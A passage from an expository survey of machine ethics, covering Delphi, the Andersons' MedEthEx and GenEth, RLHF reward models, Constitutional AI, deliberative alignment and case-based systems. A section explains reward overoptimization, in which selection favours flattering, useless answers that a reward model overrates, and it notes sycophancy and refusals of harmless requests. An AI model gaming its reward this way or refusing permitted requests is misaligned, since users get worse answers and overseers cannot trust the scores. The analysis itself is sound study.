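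*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) goes further by building such features into the reward model. One of them appears to respond to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. There are too many features for people to interpret, so GPT-4o wrote a description of each one after seeing texts that activate it. Although the features are part of the reward model's computation, the descriptions are another model's summaries and could be incomplete.

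A reward can also be readable from the start. In *Interpretable Reward Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees*, Kalra and Brown used people's preferences to train a decision tree, which computes a score from the answers to a series of simple questions. As in MedEthEx, people can read the computation itself. The Andersons had considered decision trees for GenEth but found the resulting rule less clear than the one from ILP and applicable to fewer new cases. Kalra and Brown tested their trees in two domains with visual inputs, not on chatbot replies. For the doctor's question, the first question in a readable tree might be whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous, and a person or another model would have to answer it before the tree could compute a score.

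## What did larger data and open-ended domains make possible, and at what cost?

A decision tree that first tests whether a refusal is fully autonomous is useful only if someone can make that judgment. The Andersons' programs always depended on such human judgments. People had to choose a dilemma with two possible actions, list the features that mattered, and score both actions on each feature.

The Andersons' article in Scientific American opens with an imagined robot settling a dispute between two residents of an assisted-living facility who want the television remote for different shows. The robot gives it to one of them and explains to the other that he watched his favorite show the day before. The robot the Andersons had built could not yet handle this situation, because it weighed harm, benefit and autonomy, and none of these covers taking turns. To handle such disputes, an ethicist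 would have to add a duty of fairness, decide what each fairness score means and supply cases in which fairness conflicts with the other duties.

Even then, something must work out the scores each time two residents disagree. *GENETH* treats time and probability as "meta-features", which affect an action's scores but are not ethical features themselves, and leaves other parts of the machine to handle them. This keeps the principle short, but it moves much of the difficulty to those parts.

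### How quickly the cases multiply

MedEthEx had only 18 possible cases because the two actions always had opposite scores for harm and benefit. Without such restrictions, a duty scored from −k to +k has 4k + 1 possible differentials, so d duties on that scale have (4k + 1)^d possible combinations. The number grew quickly as the ethicist entered GenEth's driving cases:

| Case entered | What it added | Possible combinations of differentials |
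|---|---|---|
| Swerve | Three duties, scored from −1 to +1 | 5³ = 125 |
| Hospital | Two more duties on the same scale | 5⁵ = 3,125 |
| Hay bale | A scale from −2 to +2 for collision and harm | 5³ × 9² = 10,125 |
| Racing | The same wider scale for speed | 5² × 9³ = 18,225 |

Swapping the two actions turns one combination into another, so the last figure represents about 9,100 distinct comparisons. GenEth learned its driving principle from six comparisons. If the eldercare robot scored all seven of its duties from −2 to +2, it would have 9⁷ combinations, or about 4.8 million.

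An ethicist doesn't need to judge every case because, as with MedEthEx, one verdict often settles others. But six verdicts leave many cases unsettled, including that of the driver who leaves his lane to avoid a child, and the program decides these using its inductive bias. To cover more of life with this method, the Andersons would have had to get many more verdicts or trust the program's guesses more often.

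### Describing the situation in words

A pretrained language model avoids this work because its input is ordinary text. During pretraining, it learns to predict words across a very large collection of writing. It converts each sentence into long lists of numbers, which training adjusts to improve its predictions. These numbers take the place of the Andersons' duty scores, except that nobody decides in advance what each one stands for. Developers can then train the model further on examples of moral judgment. The labelers don't need to explain that bears are dangerous or that children need protection, since the pretraining text already includes a great deal about both.

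Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, is the clearest test of this approach with moral judgments from a crowd. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages of building it. Delphi began as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Some of the researchers had earlier helped train a version of T5 on common-sense questions. The team then trained that version on 1.7 million moral judgments, which they call the Commonsense Norm Bank.

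Delphi takes a short description and returns a label (good, bad or discretionary) with a phrase such as "it's rude", unlike a chatbot or a reward model. Its labelers mostly judged conduct, whereas InstructGPT's labelers ranked the overall quality of answers, so Delphi is more direct evidence of what a model can learn from a crowd's moral judgments.

| Source | Training examples | What people judged |
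|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Everyday actions, with rules such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Moral and immoral actions in short narratives |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Whether online posts were offensive |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Simple situations with clear answers |

These figures are higher than the number of separate judgments people made, because one judgment could produce several training examples. Jiang and colleagues used templates to turn statements into questions, combined actions with different amounts of context, and reversed rules to create false ones. For example, they could change the rule about protecting feelings to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and pair it with the answer "no, it is kind".

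The labelers were mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that three of the five datasets behind the original Delphi drew their situations wholly or largely from a single Reddit forum, "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

### What Delphi could do

Delphi could distinguish situations that differed by only a few words. It labeled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations that added context to simple actions. When the extra context made people's judgments more or less favorable, Delphi's answers always moved in the same direction, but the size of the change matched only 74.5% of the time.

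In the main test, crowdworkers checked Delphi's answers to 1,000 examples it had not seen in training. They accepted 92.8% of the answers, slightly more than the 92.1% reported in 2021. The workers judged whether each answer was plausible, which is an easier standard to meet than whether they would have given the same answer.

Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 60.2% and GPT-4, a much stronger model from 2023, scored 79.5%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training alone does not enable language models to fully predict human moral judgment. However, the comparison favors Delphi, which was trained on a huge number of examples from the same sources as the test. GPT-3 reached 82.8% with at most 30 examples in its prompt, so part of the gap came from the lack of examples showing what kind of answer the test required.

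### Where it failed

Once the public could type in anything, people quickly found bad answers. The Carnegie Council, an ethics organization, reports that visitors easily obtained racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. Delphi also rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, and rated it as wasteful only at $15 billion. The magazine Nautilus found that Delphi rated becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the researchers themselves reported trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry.

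To measure bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them. The rate was 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class, and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation. Adding the word "should" before "have" reduced the overall rate to 0.2%.

The researchers take this as a sign that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as the world's injustices. The original wording is also ambiguous, because a statement about the rights of people in North Korea could be about morality or about what their government allows. Some of the apparent bias may come from a different reading of the sentence. But a person asking for moral advice is unlikely to know that one word can change the answer this much. MedEthEx avoided this problem because its users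 never wrote sentences for it to interpret.

Delphi's knowledge of other cultures was also uneven. It labeled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it labeled eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

### The case against averaging moral opinion

Talat and colleagues think better data would not solve Delphi's main problems. They first argue that training on labels that mix rudeness, risk, religious prohibition and moral wrong teaches a model to treat them as one kind of thing. Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is sensible medical advice but hardly a moral judgment. Its answer to a Mormon drinking coffee was "you shouldn't", which reflects a religious rule.

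Talat and colleagues also object that a system that tells someone "you shouldn't" is prescribing conduct, even though the researchers presented Delphi as a description of people's moral views. Much depends on the wording. "Most of these labelers would call this rude" is a prediction that researchers can check, while "it's rude" leaves out whose view it is. The website added a disclaimer within days of its launch, and later made visitors accept terms before asking a question, but Delphi kept giving answers of the "it's rude" kind.

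Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgments, because they argue that there is no independent measurement to check the result against. When Francis Galton reported in 1907 that the average of many people's guesses about an ox's weight was very close to the true weight, he could compare the two because the ox had been weighed. Prejudice against Roma people is widespread in parts of Europe, and a model trained on majority opinion there could learn it. Societies have given up accepted views, such as the defense of slavery, partly because dissenters argued against them. Nobody can change a fixed average of past opinions by arguing with it, and the people it affects have no way to contest it.

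Nobody is clearly accountable for the result either. The crowdworkers were responsible for their own judgments, but they neither control nor know about the new verdicts a model derives from them. A driver who disputes a decision made by GenEth's principle can at least ask the ethicist about the case behind it. Talat and colleagues would rather make machines safe the way seat belts make cars safe, by protecting people without any moral reasoning. Such machines would resemble Moor's implicit ethical agents.

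Jiang and colleagues answer several of these points in the 2025 version. They defend including both moral and social norms, arguing that no one can draw a coherent line between them. They release the judgments without endorsing them as correct, and say that Delphi is not ready to guide people's daily decisions. They also respond to the worry that moral disagreement makes the project hopeless, citing research in law, anthropology and psychology that has found important similarities between societies' moral systems.

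This last reply gives a reason to expect agreement on many questions, but Talat and colleagues objected that even a large majority can be wrong. Jiang and colleagues draw on Rawls to answer that objection. Like the Andersons, they trace their method to his 1951 paper, and they add his later view that principles should also correct people's judgments. The 1951 paper's conditions are harder for them to meet, since Rawls wanted judges who had looked carefully into the facts and felt certain.

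The Delphi researchers tried two kinds of correction. For the first, they had at least three people check each answer to 78,131 questions asked on the website, then trained a new version on the results. Its disagreement with the human-rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. For the second, they combined Delphi's verdicts with ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". A program looks for the largest set of verdicts that do not contradict one another, giving some more weight than others, and takes a majority vote among those that remain. This raised accuracy on difficult questions from the website by 3.7% but lowered it on the ordinary test by 2.0%. The researchers also had to pick the rules. They say they chose Gert's as a demonstration, not an endorsement, but anyone who deployed such a system would have to defend their choice of rules.

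### How much came from the crowd?

Delphi's range may owe more to what the model learned before training on moral labels than to the labels themselves. With only 0.1% of the training examples, fewer than 2,000, it was 86.9% accurate. Training on the full set, a thousand times as many examples, raised accuracy to 93.2%, cutting errors roughly in half. Larger language models also learned better from the same labels.

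Pretraining does not fully explain the 86.9%, because the model had already trained on labeled common-sense questions. Training on the moral labels also helped the model with other tasks. When the researchers gave Delphi and the earlier versions of the model 100 examples each of judgments based on particular theories, such as utilitarianism or the ethics of duty, Delphi did better on every task.

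The kind of example mattered as well as the number. Training only on simple actions, such as "speaking", gave an accuracy of 87.1%, while training on a set one seventh the size that also included actions in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library", gave 89.7%. The Andersons had also relied on a few well-chosen cases, but a person had to supply all the relevant facts about each one.

Chatbots trained with RLHF probably depend on pretraining in a similar way. By the estimate given earlier, only about 365 of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model were requests for moral judgments. That is too few to cover most of the moral problems users might bring, so the model must have drawn on what it had learned elsewhere. The comparisons mainly make some of the many answers it could already write more likely. Reward models can also inherit preferences from pretraining.

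Pretraining makes it harder to say whose judgments a chatbot has learned. The Andersons could name their ethicist, and developers can describe their contractors, but far more people wrote the pretraining text, and most of them never meant to teach a machine ethics. In this respect, pretraining is closer than RLHF to Rzepka and Araki's proposal to collect moral opinion from the whole web, though a language model also learns from novels, insults and arguments that its developers would not want it to imitate.

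*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) examines which moral theory best fits Delphi's answers and explains why rankings alone can't determine this. A utilitarian and someone who believes in strict duties can agree that killing four people is worse than killing one, but only the utilitarian might accept killing one to save four. Similarly, the comparisons used in RLHF show which of two answers people prefer, but not whether they find either acceptable.

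### When a high score stops meaning a good answer

The 92.8% figure describes Delphi's answers to examples like those it had trained on. Many visitors to the website instead looked for questions that would make it fail. The blog AI Weirdness called it "ridiculously easy to break", especially with questions about identity. A model that rarely makes mistakes on familiar kinds of examples can still make ones that people find by searching for them.

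RLHF automates such a search. The training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, including those that were overrated. This leads to what researchers call reward overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising after the quality it is supposed to measure has begun to fall.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a chatbot writes n answers to the doctor's question and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. For 999 answers in 1,000, the score equals the answer's true quality, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The other 1 in 1,000 is confident, flattering and useless, with a quality of 0, but the reward model gives it 11.

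The chance that none of the n answers is flattering is 0.999ⁿ, in which case the best answer has an average quality of 10n / (n + 1). Otherwise, a flattering answer wins.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that a flattering answer wins | Average score of the winner | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 3% | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 10% | 10.0 | 9.0 |
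| 1,000 | 63% | 10.6 | 3.7 |

Every row uses the same reward model, which judges 99.9% of answers correctly. Choosing the highest-scoring answer works well with 10 or 30 answers, but with 1,000 it usually selects one that the model has wrongly scored highly. Someone who looked only at the score would miss this, because the score keeps rising as the number of answers grows.

Quality falls when the highest scores go mainly to answers that the reward model badly overrates. If the model's errors were small and unrelated to quality, selecting for a high score would still tend to find better answers, though less efficiently.

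Real systems show both sides of this curve. Jiang and colleagues applied a mild form of selection, using Delphi to choose among candidate sentences as another model wrote short stories. Human raters found the resulting stories more considerate and caring than those written without Delphi, and the writing was no worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarize text using a reward model's scores, and people liked the summaries less when this training went on too long. Reward models are known to score longer answers and agreement with the user too highly, so this kind of training may produce more of both.

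The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the search, much as choosing from 30 answers instead of 1,000 does. Collecting new comparisons on the chatbot's latest answers can correct mistakes in the reward that the search has found. Neither method removes mistakes nobody has found yet, and training a chatbot on the corrected reward may lead to others.

MedEthEx was largely safe from this risk because it had only two actions to choose from. But a written principle offers no general protection. The last clause of GenEth's driving principle can favor an action that is worse on all five duties, and a car that searched thousands of possible maneuvers would be more likely to find such an action. The risk comes from combining an imperfect standard with a wide choice of actions, and a chatbot has a very wide choice because it can write almost any text.

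### Acting where people disagree

*GENETH* holds that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree, but applying this rule requires a threshold for disagreement. In the Ethical Turing Test, the Andersons counted a majority as a consensus, even on the six questions where the four outside ethicists split two to two. A stricter reading of the rule would have kept the program from deciding those six cases.

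A chatbot cannot abstain in a comparable way. If the doctor asks about the patient with the facial growth, a refusal to answer is also a reply, and in some datasets labelers strongly dislike refusals. Unlike a robot choosing between notifying and not notifying, however, a chatbot can explain why ethicists might disagree. Whether it learns to do so depends on whether labelers prefer that explanation to a definite answer.

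Developers could try to apply the Andersons' rule to text by having a system withhold its verdict on questions where people disagree. Jiang and colleagues collected five judgments on each of a set of difficult questions from Delphi's website and reported the results separately for questions on which all five people agreed. But disagreement is known only for questions people have already judged, so the system would have to predict it for new ones. Delphi's "discretionary" label doesn't serve this purpose, because it marks choices that are up to the individual, such as what to eat for lunch, and people may disagree most strongly about acts that both sides consider a moral matter.

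The Andersons' rule also assumes that someone else can make the decision. EthEl could notify an overseer, and MedEthEx left the final choice to a doctor. A person who asks a chatbot late at night whether to press his father to accept surgery may have nobody else to ask, and he will have to decide even if the chatbot doesn't answer.

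## Can expert judgment and readable principles be had at scale?

MedEthEx and GenEth turned ethicists' verdicts into readable clauses, while InstructGPT and Delphi used the judgments of contractors and crowdworkers to train networks that people can't read. Before chatbots became common, researchers also tried training unreadable networks on expert judgments and deriving readable principles from crowd judgments.

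Cases chosen by an expert don't guarantee a readable result, as the philosopher Marcello Guarini's neural network shows. It learned from cases of killing and letting die to sort situations into permissible and impermissible ones. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) analyzes how it does this. The network's internal units place some situations closer together than others, and Guarini interprets this arrangement as a set of implicit reasons, but the network can't output those reasons. He suggests that another process could use the arrangement to reason from similar cases, which would at least give people something to compare.

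Crowds have also produced readable results. The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2018) used the choices of about 1.3 million visitors to estimate how much weight each gave to features of the people at risk, then averaged the weights into a single model that can rank new outcomes. Anyone can look up the weight on a feature and object to it. But the average may be a view that nobody holds. If half the visitors strongly favor passengers and the other half favor pedestrians just as strongly, the averaged model ranks the two equally.

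Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues applied a similar idea to kidney exchanges, which match patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. Laypeople chose between patients who differed in age, drinking habits and other health problems. Each feature had two levels, which made eight kinds of patient, and the researchers used the choices to score each kind with the Bradley–Terry model. The matching program uses the scores only to break ties between plans that would give kidneys to the same number of people. A patient who loses such a tie can find out that his drinking counted against him and argue that it shouldn't.

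| | Readable result | Opaque result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts supply the judgments | MedEthEx, GenEth | Guarini's network |
| Laypeople supply the judgments | Moral Machine voting model, kidney-exchange scores | InstructGPT's reward model, Delphi |

The systems in the readable column each depend on a short list of features that someone chose in advance or added by hand. That list, more than the labelers' expertise, makes their results readable, but it also limits their scope.

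Someone who wants to contest a decision needs more than a readable result. She should be able to trace the decision to a principle, and the principle to a judgment for which somebody is accountable. GenEth allows both steps, because its clauses can be traced to cases and the cases to an ethicist. The kidney-exchange scores allow the first step, but the second is harder because no participant is responsible for the combined score, although the hospital that adopts it could be.

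### Learning weights on named values

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues try to keep readable weights without scoring every action by hand. Their method starts with a list of named values and uses comparisons and demonstrations to learn how well each action serves each value and how much weight each person gives it. They tested it in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. They object that the Andersons' method assumes everyone affected has the same preferences, whereas theirs can learn different weights for different people.

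No weighted sum of the published scores fits MedEthEx's four patients. This method can avoid that problem because it learns the scores as well as the weights, but this makes the weights less informative. Learning that a system gives autonomy a high weight doesn't help a doctor much unless she can also check what the system counts as respecting autonomy.

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to choose between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right in 200 unavoidable collisions. Its reward came mostly from a Bradley–Terry model of human comparisons. The car chose the action with the fewest casualties in only 42.5% of the 40 test scenarios. When they replaced the human feedback with a hand-written reward, accuracy peaked at 90.3% during training. They conclude that people reward self-sacrifice over saving more lives and that the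 car learned this preference from the feedback.

The "people" were two raters from a college population, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't generalize from them. The car also never swerved left, which was the correct answer in half of the scenarios, but it did swerve right. Neither a preference for self-sacrifice nor a reluctance to act would obviously explain this difference, so the training may have failed. Both problems make the experiment poor evidence about what RLHF learns from moral comparisons.

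### Principles written before training

Another way to get readable principles is to write them first, as Anthropic's researchers did in *Constitutional AI*. In the first stage of training, the chatbot answered harmful requests, criticized each answer using a principle drawn at random from a short list, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a language model compared pairs of replies, again using a randomly drawn principle each time. The researchers trained a reward model on its choices, together with people's choices of the more helpful reply.

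Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human feedback alone, and it was more likely to explain its objections than to give an evasive answer.

The text gives no rule for which principle takes priority when two conflict, and neither do the lists that Findeis and colleagues derived from comparisons. Each comparison uses one principle chosen at random, so the reward model averages over the principles much as ordinary RLHF averages over labelers. Someone could trace a single training comparison to a principle, but the chatbot's advice reflects all the comparisons together.

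In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The organizers kept those with broad support, merged similar ones and reworded them for training. Roughly half the content of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own list. A model trained on the public list showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. Giving people outside the company a say in the principles answers part of Misselhorn's complaint about experts, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot gave a particular answer.

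The companies' documents have since become much longer. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution explains the reasons for its guidance and relies mostly on the model's judgment, with a few absolute prohibitions. Ross similarly listed general considerations and left their weighing to judgment in the particular case. OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts more emphasis on rank, placing OpenAI's own rules above a developer's instructions and the developer's above the user's. It also includes sample requests with better and worse replies, which show how a general rule applies, somewhat as the Andersons' cases do.

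Both documents make it clear who is responsible for the principles, so a reader can quote a passage and ask the company to defend it. But when a chatbot gives bad advice, a reader can't tell from the document alone whether the text is at fault or training failed to make the model follow it.

### Breaking a policy into statements

OpenAI's rule-based rewards divide a policy into smaller pieces. Mu, Helyar and colleagues described the method in 2024 in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Researchers write short statements about a reply, for example that it contains an apology or that it passes judgment on the user. A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true of the reply. The training reward is then

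total reward = helpfulness score + Σ wᵢφᵢ

Here φᵢ is the estimated probability that statement i is true, and wᵢ is its weight. The researchers fitted the weights to a small set of examples so that good replies would outrank worse ones.

Suppose a chatbot refuses a dangerous request but scolds the user for asking. The statement about passing judgment gets a high probability and has a negative weight, so the refusal scores lower than a polite one. Someone who inspects the reward can see how much the scolding lowered the score. OpenAI reported that chatbots trained this way balanced safety and usefulness better than ones trained on human feedback about safety. When the policy changes, researchers can edit the statements and refit the weights instead of collecting new labels.

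The weighted sum resembles the formula Sharma and colleagues used to explain people's choices, but here the readable formula is part of the reward, and the rest is still an ordinary helpfulness model. The statements mostly concern how a chatbot should refuse or comply. The question of whether a depressed man's refusal is his own would be much harder to break into such statements.

### Reasoning from the policy

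Deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, teaches the model the text of the principles, whereas constitutional AI and rule-based rewards use that text to judge replies. The researchers give a request and the relevant safety policy to a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model produces reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. Another model, which also has the policy, grades these examples, and the researchers keep the good ones. They then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the resulting examples, so that it learns to recall the policy when it needs it. Finally, they use reinforcement learning with a grader that has access to the policy and the answer but not the reasoning, so that training doesn't directly reward reasoning that merely looks good.

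OpenAI reported that its o1 models, trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests.

This method comes closest, among those for chatbots, to what the Andersons wanted, because the model can cite a rule while deciding what to do. But the cited rule may have had little influence on the answer, whereas in GenEth the clause that explains a decision also determined it. One way to test a rule's influence would be to change the policy, retrain the model and see whether its answers change accordingly.

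### Rubrics written by specialists

The people who write these policies are mostly company employees. Specialists have contributed more directly through rubrics. For *HealthBench*, which OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians wrote criteria for judging replies in 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion applies to one conversation and is worth a positive or negative number of points. A language model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the reply's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

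An invented rubric for the doctor's question might have these criteria:

- explains that a competent adult may refuse treatment (+8)
- suggests checking whether relatives have put pressure on the patient (+5)
- advises her to exaggerate the risks (−6)

A reply that explains the patient's right to refuse but also advises her to exaggerate earns 2 of a possible 13 points, or 15%, and she can see exactly why. OpenAI also had physicians check some of the language model's grading, and the model agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another.

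*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) does something similar for moral reasoning. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria, collected with the help of experts in moral philosophy. Models are scored on whether they identify the relevant considerations and weigh them sensibly, so two models that reach opposite verdicts can both do well. This suits dilemmas on which ethicists disagree, where the Andersons would not have let a machine decide. Success in mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well a model did.

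These projects show that experts can supply judgments in large numbers, but the experts write many specific criteria rather than a general principle that extends to new cases. A physician's criterion for one conversation doesn't settle the next one, whereas the verdict on the cancer patient helped determine MedEthEx's answers for several other cases. Developers can use rubrics as rewards in training, but then the criteria again affect the chatbot's replies to new questions only through its parameters.

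| Method | Who writes the text | What applies it | What a person can trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional AI* | Company researchers, or the public in one version | A language model that compares replies | A training comparison to one principle |
| Rule-based rewards | Company researchers | A language model and a weighted sum | Part of a reply's reward to short statements |
| Deliberative alignment | Company policy writers | The chatbot, with a grader during training | The chatbot's stated reasoning to a policy |
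| *HealthBench* | Physicians | A language model that grades replies | A reply's grade to criteria from physicians |
| *MoReBench* | Experts in moral philosophy | A language model that grades reasoning | A grade to criteria from those experts |

These methods make some of the standards used to train or test the chatbot readable, but none of them makes the chatbot itself readable. Being able to read the standards helps people dispute them, but people still have to guess how closely the chatbot follows them.

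### Rules learned for chatbots and care robots

Other researchers have kept the Andersons' requirement that the system learn readable rules. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) argue that ILP suits ethics because it can learn from few examples and because people can inspect and adjust its rules. They combine it with answer set programming, a form of logic programming that handles rules with exceptions by letting a program conclude that something is true unless it has information to the contrary. MedEthEx's clauses cannot do this because they only compare numbers.

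(They wrongly describe MedEthEx as picking the action with the greatest weighted sum of duties.)

*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) applied the method to a customer-service chatbot. For each case, a trainer enters a customer's question, the chatbot's answer, some facts about the answer and a verdict on whether it was unethical. The program then revises its rules. The first four cases went as follows.

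| Case | Facts about the answer | Verdict | Answers the rules then count as unethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without supporting evidence | Unethical | All answers |
| 2 | Has supporting evidence | Acceptable | Those without supporting evidence |
| 3 | Exploits the customer's emotions and spreads a false belief | Unethical | No change |
| 4 | Exploits the customer's emotions but spreads no false belief | Acceptable | Those without supporting evidence, and those that spread a false belief |

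After one case, the program classified every possible answer as unethical, much as GenEth learned from its first driving case never to take control. The second case corrected the program's error.

The fourth case caused a subtler problem. According to the paper, a company shouldn't manipulate customers by deliberately making them afraid or sad. But the trainer labeled an answer that exploits emotions as acceptable because it spread no false belief. A rule that forbids exploiting emotions, with no other condition, would contradict that label, so the program can't learn the rule its designers intended. They probably needed two features, one for appealing to emotions and another for manipulating people with them. A reader can find this mistake in the rules and trace it to one label, but probably nobody would find the same mistake if a contractor had made it among thousands of comparisons.

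In *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022), a care robot learns from a human teacher in the same way. A resident named Carla asks the robot, Hal, to fetch insulin that belongs to another resident, Dave. Hal has never faced this situation, so it consults its teacher. From six labeled observations, three of them marked unethical, the program learns that taking insulin from a person is unethical unless the robot has information that the person is not diabetic. This is a sensible default, since Hal leaves Dave's insulin alone without needing proof that he is diabetic.

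The rule doesn't depend on whether Dave agrees. If Hal knows that Dave isn't diabetic, no learned rule stops it from taking his property without asking. The rule also doesn't require Hal to check whether Carla needs insulin, which could seriously harm her if she doesn't. The training data recorded only who had insulin and who was known not to be diabetic, so the program could not have learned either condition.

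In the second example, Hal learns that helping someone leave their room is unethical if the person has COVID-19. Dyoub and colleagues say that Hal would refuse when Sara, a resident who tested positive two days earlier, asks to go to the gym. The printed rule doesn't quite support this, because it applies only when the positive result and the outing have the same time. One training case even labels an outing one time step after a positive result as acceptable. Hal would need another rule for how long a result remains valid, and the background facts listed for the example don't include one.

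Both papers report small demonstrations with constructed cases, so they don't show that the rules would work in a real shop or care home.

### When trainers contradict each other

The program behind the customer-service chatbot fails if trainers give opposite labels to the same situation. Wang, Li and Bao (2024), in *Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts*, address this by relaxing the requirement that rules fit every example. Their program gives each candidate rule a score:

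score = positive examples covered − negative examples covered

When two rules conflict, the method keeps the one with the higher score. One example is a chatbot for teenagers' mental health, whose trainers disagree about whether it should restrain or encourage a user who is thinking of self-harm. If nine trainers label restraining the user as right and one labels encouraging the user as right, the rule to restrain scores much higher and is kept.

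That example is a poor test of how to handle reasonable disagreement, because nobody would want to keep the other label. If six ethicists thought the doctor should press the patient with the facial growth to reconsider and four thought she shouldn't, the same score would favor the six. The final rule would be readable, but readers couldn't tell from it that four of the ten ethicists disagreed. Majority opinion would decide, as it does in RLHF when labelers choose between two replies.

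Wang and colleagues say that the Andersons' systems ignore conflicts and can't update their rules. This is unfair to GenEth, which revises its principle after each case and asks an ethicist to resolve contradictions. The newer program resolves contradictions automatically, which makes larger and messier datasets usable, but a person no longer has to give a reason for the resolution.

### Keeping the cases as cases

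*GENETH* argues that nobody could list the preferable action for every situation, so ethical preferences have to take the form of rules. But McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, thinks it is hard, and perhaps impossible, to define an ethical principle precisely enough to deduce answers from it, because principles are abstract and the facts of a case are concrete.

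Experts link broad principles to particular facts when they explain their decisions. A board of engineers might say, for example, that an engineer failed to protect the public because he told his client about a weak beam but not the building's tenants. McLaren collected such links from a large set of professional ethics cases and built SIROCCO, a program that uses them to find principles and past cases relevant to a new situation. SIROCCO performed better with the links than without them, and better than a program that searched the full text of the cases.

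SIROCCO doesn't fit the table of expert and crowd systems because it gives no verdict. McLaren and Ashley (1999) intended it to help engineers and students analyze new cases for themselves. It passes the tracing test more easily than most of the other systems, since every principle and precedent it finds comes from a decision by an identifiable board. But the user still has to decide whether the precedents apply.

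It also needed cases written in a special, limited language, so someone had to translate each story into terms the program could compare. The need for this kind of translation also kept MedEthEx and GenEth small.

In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen and colleagues proposed a way around it. They start with questions that people might ask a chatbot about a particular field. Experts in that field identify the features that matter, and a language model varies those features to write new versions of the questions. Members of the public can then judge the cases. For the antibiotic refusal, doctors and ethicists might name the severity of the illness and the patient's understanding of it, and the language model could write dozens of stories that combine these differently. Experts thus decide what is relevant and the public helps decide what is right, whereas the Andersons gave both roles to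 the same ethicist. The collected cases can guide a chatbot as precedents, but a language model still has to determine which ones are similar, and people can't inspect how it does this as they can inspect a clause.

In *ProEthica*, Rauch and Weber (2026) use language models to do the translation that SIROCCO required of people. ProEthica helps professional ethics committees compare a situation with a code of ethics and with earlier decisions. Its first version works with cases from the Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). The board was set up in 1954, its first case appeared in 1958, and its catalog had nearly 650 cases by 2021 (NSPE, *New Ethics Case Studies Published*, 2021). That is about ten cases a year, far slower than contractors produce comparisons, but each case includes the board's reasons.

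ProEthica's language model reads a case and extracts nine kinds of information:

- the roles, circumstances and resources involved
- the relevant principles, obligations and constraints, and what the people in the case are capable of doing
- the actions and events, with their order and causes

Written definitions restrict what the model may put in each category. A user checks the results after each pass. The program then looks for similar precedents and for conflicts between principles or obligations. Every item has a record of where it came from.

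The published example concerns an engineer who used AI to prepare a report and design documents. ProEthica extracted more than 130 items from the case, and the user edited five definitions, approved three new categories and adjusted one causal chain. The program found two conflicts between principles, including one between efficiency and competence, and two between obligations. It also listed five things the engineer could have done instead, such as hiring a specialist, and compared the case with 23 similar precedents.

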